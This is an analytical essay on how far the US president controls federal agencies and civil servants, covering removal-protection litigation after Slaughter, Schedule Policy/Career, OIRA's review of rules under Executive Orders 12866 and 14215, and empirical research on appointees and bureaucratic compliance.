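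The objection to the second step is convincing because one sentence in a case about an agency head is a poor basis for discarding a rule that the Court has applied to inferior officers since 1886. *Arthrex* adds some support. The Federal Circuit had tried to solve the problem in that case by making the patent judges removable at will, but the Supreme Court instead let their director review their decisions. The Court did not rule on whether Congress may protect such judges from dismissal.

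Employment lawyers expect agencies to use the Board's decision against in-house judges across the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges' Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power* (2026). Baker and colleagues think senior managers and career attorneys could be next. Members of Congress who filed a brief for the two judges say the Board's reasoning has "no clear limiting principle", as quoted by Senator Van Hollen's office in *Federal Workforce Caucus Co-Chairs File Amicus Brief Defending Civil Service Protections*.

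On 17 June 2026 the Federal Circuit agreed to have all its judges hear the case from the start, a step its own rules describe as almost never justified. The court will consider whether the 1978 Act's protections "conflict with the President's Article II removal power" (Fed Circuit Blog, 2026). That question is broad enough to cover ordinary employees, though the court could answer it for immigration judges alone. Argument is scheduled for 10 December 2026.

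### Administrative law judges

Most administrative law judges decide Social Security claims, and an agency may remove one only if the Merit Systems Protection Board finds good cause after a hearing. The Supreme Court held in *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) that the Securities and Exchange Commission's administrative law judges are inferior officers. Challengers then argued that the judges had the two layers of protection from removal that *Free Enterprise Fund* forbids, because the Board members who had to approve their removal were protected too.

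If, under *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss Board members and agency heads at will, only the judges' own layer of removal protection remains, and the objection to two layers loses much of its force. The government can instead argue from the broad wording of *Slaughter* that even one layer is too many. The courts would have to narrow *Perkins* to accept that argument, and an agency could then dismiss a judge for ruling in favor of someone who appealed against it.

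### Other dismissals before the courts

District judges have so far been less receptive to the government than the Board was. In February 2025 the administration dismissed Mary Comans, the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency. In July 2026 Judge Michael Nachmanoff held in her case that *Perkins* remained good law after *Slaughter*. He concluded that her protection from removal clearly did not impede the president's ability to do his constitutional job.

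Her case also shows how hard it is to tell an officer from an employee. She supervised about 450 people and managed a budget of about $45 billion, yet the judge doubted that she was an officer. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, conclude that she probably was one, because regulations let her approve certain disaster costs. If *Perkins* were overruled, two managers of the same rank could have different rights because of a provision in their agencies' regulations.

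In October, Judge Jesse Furman ruled for Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in New York whom the Justice Department had dismissed the year before. Furman wrote that the government's argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (quoted in Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). In early December, another judge let a fired immigration judge's challenge go ahead (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*).

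These are trial court rulings, and the Supreme Court may not take the strongest case first. Ricketts would like the Court to start with the immigration judges' case, because both judges are military veterans and their facts are sympathetic. She worries that *Rogoff v. Trump*, which is moving quickly through the Ninth Circuit, will reach the Court sooner.

### Appealing to a Board the president controls

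The 1978 Act sends most dismissed employees to the Board before they can go to court. Congress designed that system for a Board whose members the president could not dismiss for ruling against him. He can now dismiss them, because the ruling against Cathy Harris became final when the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal on 30 June 2026. By the end of July, Baker and colleagues report, the Board had stopped publicly describing itself as independent. The administration had also moved the lawyers who draft the Board's decisions into Schedule Policy/Career, so they too had lost their protection against dismissal.

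The Fourth Circuit had suggested that employees might go straight to court if the system no longer worked as Congress intended. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in May 2026 because no party had made the argument. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Barrett, added that the argument was also wrong because presidential dismissals do not change the statute.

Comans got into court by another route. The government had argued before the Board that an Article II dismissal was outside the Board's jurisdiction, but when she sued, it argued that her case belonged there. Nachmanoff held the government to its first position. Under the Act, the Board hears only dismissals "taken under" the Act's own provisions, and the government had said that it was not using them. Judge Furman accepted the same reasoning in Comey's case. This route depends on the government citing Article II alone. If an agency also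 alleged poor performance, the employee might have to go back to the Board.

Candela argues that the Board's decision could leave some career staff worse off than private employees, who can be dismissed for no reason but not for an illegal one, such as their race. If the Board refuses to hear a case and the courts rule that only the Board can hear it, nobody may ever review the reason for the dismissal. The courts could still prevent this by letting these employees sue, as Judges Nachmanoff and Furman did.

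### Schedule Policy/Career

The administration's other method is to reclassify career jobs, which does not depend on winning the argument about Article II. In October 2020 President Trump signed an executive order creating Schedule F, a category for career jobs that influence policy. President Biden revoked it in January 2021, before it had much effect. On 20 January 2025 Trump restored it under the name Schedule Policy/Career.

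It covers jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character" that do not normally change hands with the presidency. Examples in the 2020 order included drafting regulations, supervising attorneys, and exercising substantial discretion over how an agency uses its legal powers. The author of the truck rule would be an obvious candidate. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) estimated in its April 2025 proposed rule that about 50,000 positions would move, which is roughly 2% of the workforce and about twelve times the number of political appointments a president can make.

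People in these jobs lose the right to notice, a reply and an appeal to the Board, so an agency can dismiss them at will. They must carry out the president's policies faithfully, and the 2025 order makes failure to do so grounds for dismissal, but they do not have to support him personally or politically.

OPM issued its final rule in February 2026. Challenges to the schedule were among the cases that Bednar described as still before the courts at the end of June. The central dispute is over the 1978 Act, which withholds appeal rights from people in "policy-making" and similar positions. The National Treasury Employees Union, which sued as soon as Trump signed the 2025 order, says that Congress meant political appointees. The government applies the words to any job that fits them, whoever holds it. The wording favours the government, since Congress described the position and not how its holder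 was hired, but earlier administrations had for decades used the exception for political appointees, which supports the union's reading. The parties also dispute whether employees who have already earned protection can lose it when an agency reclassifies their jobs. OPM decided in 2024 that they could not, but reversed itself in the new rule.

The government gives two main reasons for the change. The first is poor performance. The 2020 order cited a survey in which less than a quarter of federal employees thought their agency dealt with it effectively. That may justify simpler dismissal procedures, but it does not explain why they should apply only to people who work on policy. The second reason, resistance to elected leaders, better explains that limit. In the 2025 order Trump wrote of career staff "resisting and undermining" their leaders' directives. An agency can already dismiss someone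 for disobeying, but it is hard to prove that an employee worked slowly or wrote a weak draft on purpose, and a manager may not try.

Opponents fear a return to patronage. The order keeps merit hiring and requires agencies to forbid political discrimination, so a president could not simply hand out 50,000 jobs to supporters. But each agency would enforce that ban against itself, and an employee dismissed for disloyalty could not prove it before the Board. Bednar adds that job protection lets staff give unwelcome advice and report lawbreaking. In a 2024 survey, 72% of federal employees thought they could report a violation without reprisal, compared with 22.5% in a more recent survey. The questions differed, and much else happened to the workforce between the surveys, so the schedule cannot account for the whole drop.

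The danger of patronage depends mostly on who checks the reasons for a dismissal. Currently, the agency that dismisses an employee also decides whether it did so for a forbidden reason. Making employment at-will while having an outside body investigate political firings would resolve much of the government's complaint about slow procedures.

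## Directing agencies and White House review of rules

The power to dismiss an official lets the president choose who makes a decision, but he often wants a particular decision. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit ozone to whatever level protects public health "in the judgment of the Administrator". The Supreme Court has never directly decided whether a president who thinks that limit is too strict may substitute his own judgment, and *Slaughter* concerned only removal. Since 1981 presidents have mostly avoided the question by requiring agencies to send draft rules to the White House before publishing them.

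### Whose decision is it?

Elena Kagan worked in Bill Clinton's White House before she became a Supreme Court justice, and in *Presidential Administration* (2001) she defended how Clinton had run the agencies. She argued that when a statute gives a decision to an executive official, courts should presume that the president may direct that official. She reasoned that Congress probably intends this, because its members know that cabinet secretaries work for the president and that he can fire them. If members want a secretary to decide alone, they can say so in the statute, and Kagan thought the president must then respect that.

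Kagan did not extend the presumption to independent agencies. She reasoned that Congress, by protecting their members from dismissal, had shown that it did not want the president to direct these agencies. In *Slaughter*, the Court struck down that protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, but it could not change what Congress intended in 1914. On Kagan's reading, a president may now dismiss commissioners for how they vote but still has no legal right to tell them how to vote.

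The law professor Kevin Stack thinks Kagan misreads how Congress writes statutes. *The President's Statutory Powers to Administer the Laws* (2006) notes that many statutes give a power to the president by name, and that others let an official act only with the president's approval. If every grant of power to an official implicitly included the president, those extra words would be pointless. Stack concludes that the president may direct a decision only where the statute mentions him. Approval clauses could still serve a purpose on Kagan's reading, because they force the president to take part when he might prefer not to, but her reading does not explain why Congress so often names the president alone. Stack's reading is more natural, and it fits how differently Congress treated the Foreign Affairs and Treasury secretaries in 1789.

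Peter Strauss, another law professor, draws a similar conclusion from the Constitution in *Overseer, or "The Decider"?* (2007). Article II lets the president demand written opinions from department heads about "the Duties of their respective Offices", which implies that the duties belong to the offices. The president may therefore consult an official, argue with her and finally dismiss her, but she has to make the decision. Strauss thinks this matters even when the president can dismiss her at will, because an official who believes the decision is hers will weigh the evidence and the statute, and may refuse, rather than simply carry out what she sees as the president's decision.

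Unitary executive theorists deny that Congress can put an agency's decision beyond the president's control. If all executive power belongs to the president, they argue, an administrator who is given a decision by statute makes it on the president's behalf. Attorneys General have taken both sides. William Wirt advised President Monroe in 1823 that a president must see that officers do their duty but may not do it for them. Caleb Cushing wrote in 1855 that no department head could lawfully act against the president's will.

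Even Chief Justice Taft qualified the president's "general administrative control" in *Myers*, a phrase the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Slaughter*. On the same page as that phrase, he wrote that Congress might assign some duties so specifically to one officer as to "raise a question whether the President may overrule" that officer's reading of the law. He added that a president may not properly influence an official who is deciding an individual's case after a hearing, but may afterwards treat the decision as a reason to dismiss the official.

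*Arthrex*, the 2021 case about patent judges, is the closest the Court has recently come to ruling on control of decisions rather than jobs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a Senate-confirmed officer must, "at some level", direct and supervise the executive power that inferior officers use, so the director of the patent office had to be able to overrule the judges, not just choose which of them heard a case. The Court did not go beyond the director or suggest that the president could decide a patent case himself, so Strauss could accept everything in the opinion on this point. A unitarian can extend the argument and say that the president must be able to overrule the director.

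### When an agency head refuses an order

Suppose the president orders the Secretary of Transportation to issue the weaker truck rule, and the Secretary refuses. If the statute allows the weaker rule, Kagan and the unitarians would say that the Secretary has disobeyed a lawful order, while Strauss and Stack would say that he was entitled to refuse. On most accounts the order is not itself a rule, so this disagreement has limited effect on what the president does next.

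The president can ask the Secretary for written reasons and try to change his mind. The president can also have OIRA, the White House office that reviews draft rules, delay the strict rule, though not indefinitely. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1986), a federal judge held that the White House could not use its review to delay an EPA rule beyond a deadline set by Congress.

If persuasion fails, the president can dismiss the Secretary. Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, the deputy normally takes over, or the president can pick another Senate-confirmed official or a senior employee of the department, usually for up to 210 days. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a vacancy the president created by firing someone. The acting Secretary can then issue the weaker rule, but normally has to publish a proposal first, consider public comments and give reasons that a court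 will uphold.

The remaining option is for the president to sign the rule himself, which presidents have generally avoided. Prakash's version of the theory would allow it, but under Stack's reading of the statute the signature would have no legal effect.

In 1833, Andrew Jackson wanted to take the government's money out of the Second Bank of the United States, but the Bank's charter left that decision to the Treasury Secretary. Louis McLane opposed the move, so Jackson transferred him to the State Department. William Duane, the next Secretary, also refused. Jackson insisted that he had every right to direct Duane, but he dismissed him rather than give the order himself. Duane's replacement, Roger Taney, gave the order. The Senate censured Jackson and refused to confirm Taney, but the money did not go back to the Bank.

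### How a draft rule goes through review

White House review gives the president a way to change a decision before anyone has openly refused him. Clark (2025), in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, explained the procedure to agencies that were new to it. Jeffrey Clark was then OIRA's acting head. The truck rule would go through the following steps, once as a proposal and again in its final form:

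1. **Draft.** The department's staff write the rule, and its leaders approve the text as the view of the whole department.
2. **Significance.** An OIRA official called a desk officer normally responds within ten working days on whether the rule is "significant". A rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, interfere with another agency's work, materially change the budgetary effects of grants or benefits, or raise "novel legal or policy issues", including ones about the president's priorities. That last category lets OIRA call in almost any rule it cares about. The department may publish other rules without further review.
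3. **Cost-benefit analysis.** For a rule above the $100 million line, the department estimates what would happen with the rule and without it, and compares stricter and looser versions. Here it would set the cost of new equipment against the deaths and injuries avoided, and discount future amounts at 3% and 7% a year.
4. **Comments from other agencies.** OIRA sends the draft to White House policy offices and to agencies with an interest in it. The EPA might comment on fuel use, for instance. Reviewers check the draft against the law and the evidence, and also against the president's priorities. Their comments go through OIRA and normally stay confidential. Companies and campaign groups may ask for a meeting, but officials mostly just listen.
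5. **Return or clearance.** OIRA normally has up to 90 days. If it clears the rule, with or without changes, the department may publish. It may instead return the draft because the analysis is poor or the rule conflicts with the president's policies, or the department may withdraw it.

Clark called formal return letters a last resort. The best-known one concerned a stricter ozone limit that Lisa Jackson, the EPA's Administrator, had sent to OIRA in 2011. On 2 September that year, President Obama announced that he had asked her to withdraw it, and Cass Sunstein, who then ran OIRA, returned the draft the same day. The Clean Air Act leaves the limit to the Administrator's judgment. Formally, Jackson exercised that judgment by complying with Obama's request, but in practice he made the decision, and no court had to rule on whether he had the authority to make it.

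### From Reagan's order to Clinton's

Congress created OIRA in 1980 to reduce the paperwork the government demands of the public, but the office's power to review rules comes from presidents. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025) traces that power to Executive Order 12291, which Ronald Reagan signed in February 1981. The order required most agencies to send their draft rules to the White House budget office, which includes OIRA, and to analyse the costs and benefits of the major ones. Reagan's Justice Department approved the order cautiously. Its lawyers thought presidential supervision was easier to justify when it did not purport "wholly to displace, but only to guide and limit" an official's discretion.

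Ahmed, Menand and Rosenblum argue in *The Making of Presidential Administration* (2024) that Reagan broke with the past by claiming authority over agencies from Article II. Under what they call "administration under law", earlier presidents who wanted more control had sought it from Congress, which often granted it temporarily or on conditions. Witnesses told Congress that Reagan had, in effect, amended the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on agency rulemaking, by decree. In *Chadha* and *Bowsher*, the Supreme Court then weakened Congress's means of resistance, and Clinton's election ended most Democratic opposition.

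According to Ahmed and colleagues, scholars in the mid-1990s were choosing between Kagan's view that a president may direct agencies unless Congress forbids it and the unitarians' view that Congress cannot forbid it. Hardly anyone still asked whether the president needed Congress's permission to direct them. Ahmed and colleagues accuse Kagan of helping to sideline that question by presenting the history as steady progress towards rational government and leaving out the fight over deregulation that had driven it.

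They make a strong case that presidential direction became normal through executive orders and acquiescence, without a statute or ruling settling the matter. They are less convincing on how new it was. Jackson and Cushing had claimed the power to direct officials long before Reagan, and Nixon, Ford and Carter had each run some form of White House review. Congress also went beyond acquiescence in 1986 when, after briefly cutting off OIRA's funds, it made the office's head subject to Senate confirmation. This suggests that members had decided to supervise the reviews rather than end them. But Congress could accept the president's power to review a rule without accepting that he could make the final decision on it.

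In September 1993, Clinton replaced Reagan's order with Executive Order 12866, which is still the basis of the review system. He limited review to significant rules and provided that the president would settle disputes that OIRA and an agency could not resolve. He also declared that the order did not displace the agencies' legal authority. Clinton then went beyond review by publicly instructing agency heads to start work on particular policies. Kagan counted 107 such directives, compared with nine from Reagan and four from George H. W. Bush.

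In April 2023, Joe Biden tried to reduce the number of reviews by raising the economic threshold to $200 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules*. By April 2025, the threshold was back at $100 million.

### Order 14215 and the independent agencies

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), Reagan's administration considered reviewing the rules of independent agencies but left them out. Every later president also left them out until Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14215 on 18 February 2025, which extended review to them by changing the definition of "agency" in Clinton's order. Clark gave the newly covered bodies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Trade Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, until 21 April to comply. The nuclear regulator must now submit guidance as well as rules,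 according to McGuire, who tracks for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance how the change affects the regulator's timetable.

A commission's members still vote on its rules. Clark advised them to adopt any changes from the review in a single vote at the end, so that they would not reveal in a public meeting what they had discussed confidentially with the White House.

The order *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025) covers much more than the review of rules. It has the White House budget director set performance standards for the heads of independent agencies and allows the director to block an agency's spending on particular activities if the restriction is lawful. Each agency must also create a post for a White House liaison, a political appointee, and submit its strategic plan for approval.

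Trump's order exempts the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors and the Federal Open Market Committee in the "conduct of monetary policy". It applies to the Board only for work "directly related to its supervision and regulation of financial institutions". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Reins in Independent Agencies* (2025) describes an exception for monetary policy alone, but the word "only" in the order makes the exception wider. It seems to also cover work that is neither monetary policy nor supervision, such as running a payment system for banks. Trump did not say who decides when a rule involves both monetary policy and supervision.

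The provision on legal interpretation may be the most far-reaching. The president's and the Attorney General's opinions on questions of law are now "controlling on all employees" in their official work. Employees may not present a different reading as the government's position in rules, guidance or court unless the president or the Attorney General has authorised it. The order uses a statutory definition of "employee" that includes officers whom the president appoints, so it covers commissioners as well as their staff. Departments had long treated the Attorney General's legal opinions as binding. Trump extended that practice to the independent agencies and made the president's own legal opinions binding too.

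A president can direct a decision indirectly by interpreting the statute behind it. If a statute requires a truck rule to be "practicable", for example, the president could read that word as excluding any equipment that costs more than a certain amount. The Secretary would still sign the rule, but could not officially defend a stricter one. The president's reading does not bind judges, who since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) decide for themselves what a statute means. But it may still prevail if nobody sues, or if the stricter rule never reaches a court.

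Trump also included a clause that preserves "the authority granted by law" to agencies and their heads. Most executive orders contain such a clause, so it is weak evidence of what he believes. But it means that even in this order he does not claim the power to issue rules in an agency's place.

### OIRA's size and speed

The Congressional Research Service counts 90 staff at OIRA in 1981, 43 in 2015 and an estimated 58 in 2025. Some of them do work other than reviewing rules. The office must also approve the forms and surveys that agencies send to the public, and it can have more than 1,000 of these under review at a time. It also oversees federal statistics and privacy policy. In January 2025 a commercial staff directory listed 62 people at OIRA, about four of them in the transportation and security branch, which is likely responsible for the truck rule.

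*Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews 2026) compiles the number and average length of reviews from OIRA's database. The table shows them beside the Congressional Research Service's fiscal-year staff figures.

| Year | Staff | Reviews | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 61 | 2,523 | 29 |
| 1994 | 53 | 831 | 31 |
| 2013 | 44 | 418 | 137 |
| 2017 | 46 | 237 | 68 |
| 2024 | 58 (estimate) | 554 | 81 |
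| 2025 | 58 (estimate) | 449 | 78 |

The number of OIRA reviews fell by two-thirds between 1991 and 1994, mainly because Clinton limited them to significant rules. Since then OIRA has reviewed fewer rules and spent longer on each, as one would expect if the easier ones had dropped out. Review times peaked in 2013, when a backlog built up.

Of OIRA's 449 reviews in 2025, 98 were of economically significant rules, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*. Those reviews took an average of 40 days, compared with 89 days for the others. Agencies sent OIRA more than 1,300 proposals that year, Fox News reported, so OIRA probably decided that most were not significant enough to review.

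In October 2025 OMB, the White House budget office, shortened the time limits for reviewing rules that reduce regulation. Its memorandum *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* presumes a maximum of 28 days for most of these rules, and 14 days where an agency is dealing with a rule that is unlawful on its face. Arnold & Porter's *New OMB Memorandum Signals Push to Accelerate Deregulatory Actions* (2025) says these limits replace the traditional 90 days. The 2025 average mostly covers reviews from before the change, so it cannot show whether OIRA is meeting the new limits.

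The workload has probably grown since. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2026) found that the government's July 2026 list of planned rules had almost 400 more active entries than the spring 2025 list, though the total was within its recent range. OIRA's *Executive Order Review Search Results* listed 181 pending reviews in late November 2026, compared with 97 at the start of January 2025. Some of the 181 came from agencies that were exempt before Order 14215, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

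### What review misses

Agencies published 2,441 final rules in 2025, by Crews's count, and OIRA reviewed 174 final or interim final rules, about 7%. Most of the rest were routine, such as orders to inspect a part on one model of aircraft. Agencies and the president also published 19,280 notices and other documents, and OIRA reviewed 58 notices.

White House review only partly covers guidance. Agencies use guidance to tell companies how they interpret a rule, and companies often follow it as if it were a rule itself. Clark treated guidance as subject to review, and the reviews pending in November 2026 included a draft from the Food and Drug Administration on radiation doses in drug studies. But OIRA has to know that a document exists and judge it significant before reviewing it. Clark's definition also leaves out internal instructions that are not meant to have a substantial effect on the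 public, so a memo on which kinds of truck inspectors should stop might never reach the White House.

Agencies make much of their policy through guidance and other less formal means. OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025* counted 646 deregulatory actions, of which only 218 changed the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of rules in force. The others included changes to guidance and policies.

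OIRA's review does not cover enforcement. After the truck rule takes effect, the department decides how many inspectors to hire, which companies to visit and what penalties to accept. It can weaken a strict rule by rarely enforcing it, without publishing anything that OIRA would see. Review also excludes most rules about military and foreign affairs, and decisions about particular people and companies, including benefit claims, licences and the judgments of in-house courts. OIRA cannot review a rule that an agency never drafts. It may send a "prompt letter" suggesting a rule, but the agency has to write it.

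Order 14215 gives the president some influence over this work. His legal interpretations bind the lawyers who bring enforcement cases, and his budget director can cut off money for a whole category of an independent agency's investigations. The president can use these powers to stop an agency from pursuing a type of case, but not to control individual decisions such as which truck an inspector pulls over.

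## How much presidents control the bureaucracy in practice

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had worked in Harry Truman's White House, argued in *Presidential Power* (1960) that presidential power "is the power to persuade". Officials have budgets, careers and supporters of their own to protect, so a president gets results mainly by convincing them that what he wants suits them too. In the summer of 1952, Truman liked to predict that if General Dwight Eisenhower became president, he would sit at the desk and say "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen, because the job "won't be a bit like the Army" (Neustadt, cited in Mayer, *With the Stroke of a Pen*, 2001).

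Neustadt allowed that people sometimes simply obey a president's order. He studied Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur, Truman's seizure of the steel mills and Eisenhower's use of troops to integrate a school in Little Rock. In each case, everyone knew the president himself had given the order, and the order was clear and public. The people who received it had everything they needed to carry it out, and they accepted his right to give it. Neustadt thought these five conditions were seldom all met.

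Later scholars thought Neustadt had made presidents look too weak. Fred Greenstein points out that Neustadt wrote about Eisenhower while Eisenhower was still in office, and largely from the public record. Greenstein found in Eisenhower's papers that he led much more actively than he let people see. Mayer complains that Neustadt's followers neglected formal powers. In January 1995 Congress would not pass $40 billion in loan guarantees for Mexico, so President Clinton committed $20 billion on his own authority from a fund that Congress had created in 1934 to protect the dollar. Truman himself ordered the armed forces to desegregate in 1948, though the Army did not abolish its last segregated units until 1954.

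Much of the disagreement between Neustadt and Mayer comes from looking at different kinds of orders. The Mexican guarantees needed a few Treasury officials and money that already existed, while desegregating the military needed thousands of officers to change how they ran their units.

### When it pays to let an official decide

A simple model explains why a president would delegate decisions. Suppose the truck rule that best serves the president's own values, θ, depends on facts that the department's engineers know and he does not, such as how often brakes fail. The engineers know θ but would like a rule that differs from it by b, so if the president leaves the choice to them, they pick θ + b. If his loss is the square of the distance between the rule he gets and θ, his loss from delegating is b².

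If the president decides alone, his best choice is the average of θ's possible values. He will usually miss, losing s² on average, where s is the standard deviation of θ. He should therefore delegate when b is smaller than s. With b = 0.4 and s = 0.5, he loses 0.16 by delegating and 0.25 by deciding alone, so he does better by delegating even though the engineers disagree with him. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured b or s for a real agency.

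A president who wants to reduce the loss of 0.16 may look for a more loyal official, but that official may also know less. If the new official's errors about the facts have a standard deviation of e, the loss from delegation is b² + e². With b = 0.1 and e = 0.45, the loss is about 0.21, which is worse than keeping the engineers. The president could instead reduce s by getting better information himself. If s fell to 0.3, the loss from deciding alone would be 0.09, and he should overrule the engineers.

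The model leaves out the limits on a president's time. Even a president who knew everything about brakes would have less time for other decisions each time he made one himself. The model also assumes that he has an ideal rule in mind. The officials whom Bernstein and Rodríguez interviewed described presidential priorities that took shape while agencies were working on a policy, so on many questions there was no ideal rule from which to measure the distance b.

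### Appointees change what agencies do

The oldest tool for reducing b is the power to appoint, and it seems to work. Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tracked the output of seven agencies from the late Carter years into the early Reagan years and checked whether it shifted when politicians used one of their tools. All seven responded. New appointees had the most effect, more than budget changes, new legislation, signals from Congress or reorganisations.

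This evidence comes from one transition between two very different presidents, where control would be easier to detect, and other things also changed in 1981. But later work also suggests that presidents influence agencies. Acs and Cameron found no signs that agencies were avoiding White House review of their rules. They found that agencies under George W. Bush produced fewer rules below the threshold for economic significance, and that appointees inside the agencies, rather than the review, seemed to be responsible.

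Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, studied who decides which rules an agency works on, using a survey from the second half of 2020 of 492 appointees and senior career officials whose jobs involved rulemaking. Respondents in ordinary executive agencies ranked political appointees, the White House and the president's budget office as the most influential groups, ahead of career staff, Congress, the courts and the businesses their agencies regulated. In executive agencies, 77.3% of respondents said their agency's policy agenda had changed moderately or significantly after Trump's first inauguration.

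The figure for independent commissions was lower, at 60.4%, but still too high to suggest that they were independent in practice. Respondents there rated the White House as less influential than career staff, Congress or industry, but they rated appointees as even more influential than respondents in executive agencies did. Bednar explains that presidents have usually won a partisan majority on a commission within two years, and can often name the chair, who controls the agenda in most commissions. Before the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, he told the podcast Minnesota Law Now that presidents could usually get what they wanted from these agencies in day-to-day policymaking. If so, the power to dismiss commissioners mostly gives presidents control they would have gained anyway, but sooner. It matters most in a president's first two years and when his own appointees disagree with him.

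Only 9% of the executives who received the survey completed it, and their answers about influence are impressions from a single administration. However, the survey's organisers asked a broader question in both 2014 and 2020, and it produced a similar ranking under Obama, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to Trump.

### Who "the White House" is

Setting an agenda leaves most decisions still to be made. For *Inside the Administrative State*, Bressman and Vandenbergh (2006) interviewed 30 of the 34 living people who had held Senate-confirmed policy posts at the EPA under George H. W. Bush and Clinton (1989 to 2001). They put 107 questions to these officials, who had received the White House's instructions, whereas earlier researchers had mostly interviewed the people who gave such instructions.

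Nearly all the respondents had seen both OIRA and other White House offices take part in the agency's rulemaking. But many said these offices were heavily involved in a few rules and not at all in the rest, including some that cost the economy more than $100 million a year. One respondent said OIRA "let most of it go by". Respondents could see no basis for the selection other than the professional or political interests of particular White House staff.

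White House offices also often fought one another. Respondents named as many as nineteen that became involved, though the president himself seldom did. An EPA official who was losing an argument with OIRA might seek support from the Vice President's staff or the Council on Environmental Quality, while the Energy Department sought it from someone else. OIRA won more of the arguments over details, and other offices tended to win the big political ones.

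OIRA also had leanings of its own. Three-quarters of the EPA appointees surveyed said that it often or always pushed to make rules less protective of health and the environment. Answers differed little between the Bush and Clinton administrations, although the two presidents had different environmental policies. About 70% thought OIRA's career staff at least sometimes acted independently of their political superiors. The appointees had reason to resent the office that reviewed their rules, so their account of its motives deserves some caution. Their description of who attended meetings is more reliable. It implies that what lawyers describe as direction by "the president" was often one group of his staff prevailing over another.

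### What becomes of an executive order

An executive order is the closest thing a president has to a direct command. *Executive orders are not always effective* (Kennedy 2014) summarises a study of how agencies responded to orders from 1989 to 2011. Kennedy counted an agency as responding if it published a final rule that cited the order as part of its authority.

| What the order did | Chance that an agency responded with a rule |
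|---|---|
| Baseline for any order | just under 2.5% |
| Named the agency | about 8.5% |
| Asked for a formal rule | about 35% |
| Named the agency and asked for a rule | over 67% |

The first figure is a poor measure of compliance because many orders set up an advisory committee or do something else that needs no rule. An agency can also obey an order by changing its guidance or its inspections, which Kennedy did not count. The last figure is more informative because it covers only orders that told a named agency to write a rule. About a third of the time, no rule appeared. The orders that worked best were those that left the least doubt about who had to do what, which is consistent with Neustadt's account.

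Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025), in *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, applied the same measure to 103 orders issued between 1988 and 2004 to test whether it mattered who had drafted them. On average, it made little difference whether the White House had consulted the agency. But agencies that Congress had insulated from the president responded less when the White House wrote an order without them. Agencies also responded more when orders were specific and when they had the capacity to comply. *Slaughter* removes one important kind of insulation, so the effect of insulation may weaken, but the effects of specificity and capacity don't depend on the president's power to remove officials.

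The White House's control also depends on its own capacity. *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control* (Bolton, Potter and Thrower 2016) examined more than 22,000 rules that OIRA reviewed. Politics affected how long reviews took, but they also took longer when OIRA had too few staff and too much work. At those times, the president found it harder to speed up his priority rules. *Beyond Structure and Process*, an archival study of OIRA's early years, attributes the office's success less to Reagan's 1981 order than to a decade of earlier experiments and Reagan's continued investment in its staff and reputation.

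### How much do career officials resist?

Presidents of both parties have blamed failures on civil servants who disagree with them. Rachel Potter's *Bending the Rules* (2019) gives the most detailed account of how civil servants could get their way. An agency that expects opposition to a rule can write a long, technical explanation that outsiders struggle to follow, choose how long the public has to comment, and finish the rule quickly while friendly politicians are in charge or delay it until they return. Potter found patterns in the timing and presentation of rules that fit this account. But the patterns do not show whether career staff or their appointed bosses made the choices, and some rules may take longer simply because they are harder to write.

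Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu measured the effect of disagreement more directly in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023). They matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations, then compared how the same contracting officers performed under presidents of their own party and of the other party. Cost overruns were about 8% higher when the officer and the president belonged to different parties. The researchers attribute this to lower morale, which makes more sense than sabotage, since a Democratic officer gains nothing when an office building costs too much under a Republican president. They also found that career staff, unlike appointees, did not leave in large numbers when the presidency changed parties.

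An 8% difference in overruns is a real cost, but it is much smaller than we would expect if the bureaucracy refused to work for one party. Kennedy found that an agency's general political leaning made no noticeable difference to whether it acted on an executive order, but the leaning of its head did. Bednar cites Marissa Golden's study of the Reagan years, in which career staff mostly deferred to appointees even on policies they disliked. Deliberate resistance does happen, and the people who do it have good reason to hide it from researchers. Still, on this evidence, resistance explains fewer of presidents' failures than their complaints suggest.

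### Loyalty and competence

Even if appointees are a president's best tool of control, adding more of them may not increase that control. Kennedy found that agencies with a larger share of appointees responded to executive orders less often. He suggests that these agencies were less well managed, but he did not test this.

David Lewis has the best evidence for that explanation. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007) uses the scores George W. Bush's own budget office gave federal programmes. Programmes under politically appointed bureau chiefs scored lower than those under career chiefs, and the career chiefs' longer service and experience in the bureau helped explain the gap. The gap could also arise because presidents send appointees to programmes already in trouble, which Lewis could only partly rule out by comparing similar programmes. *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency* (2011) adds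 that presidents give many posts to supporters as rewards, so more appointees can leave a president with less control. In the delegation model, a president who adds such appointees lowers b and raises e.

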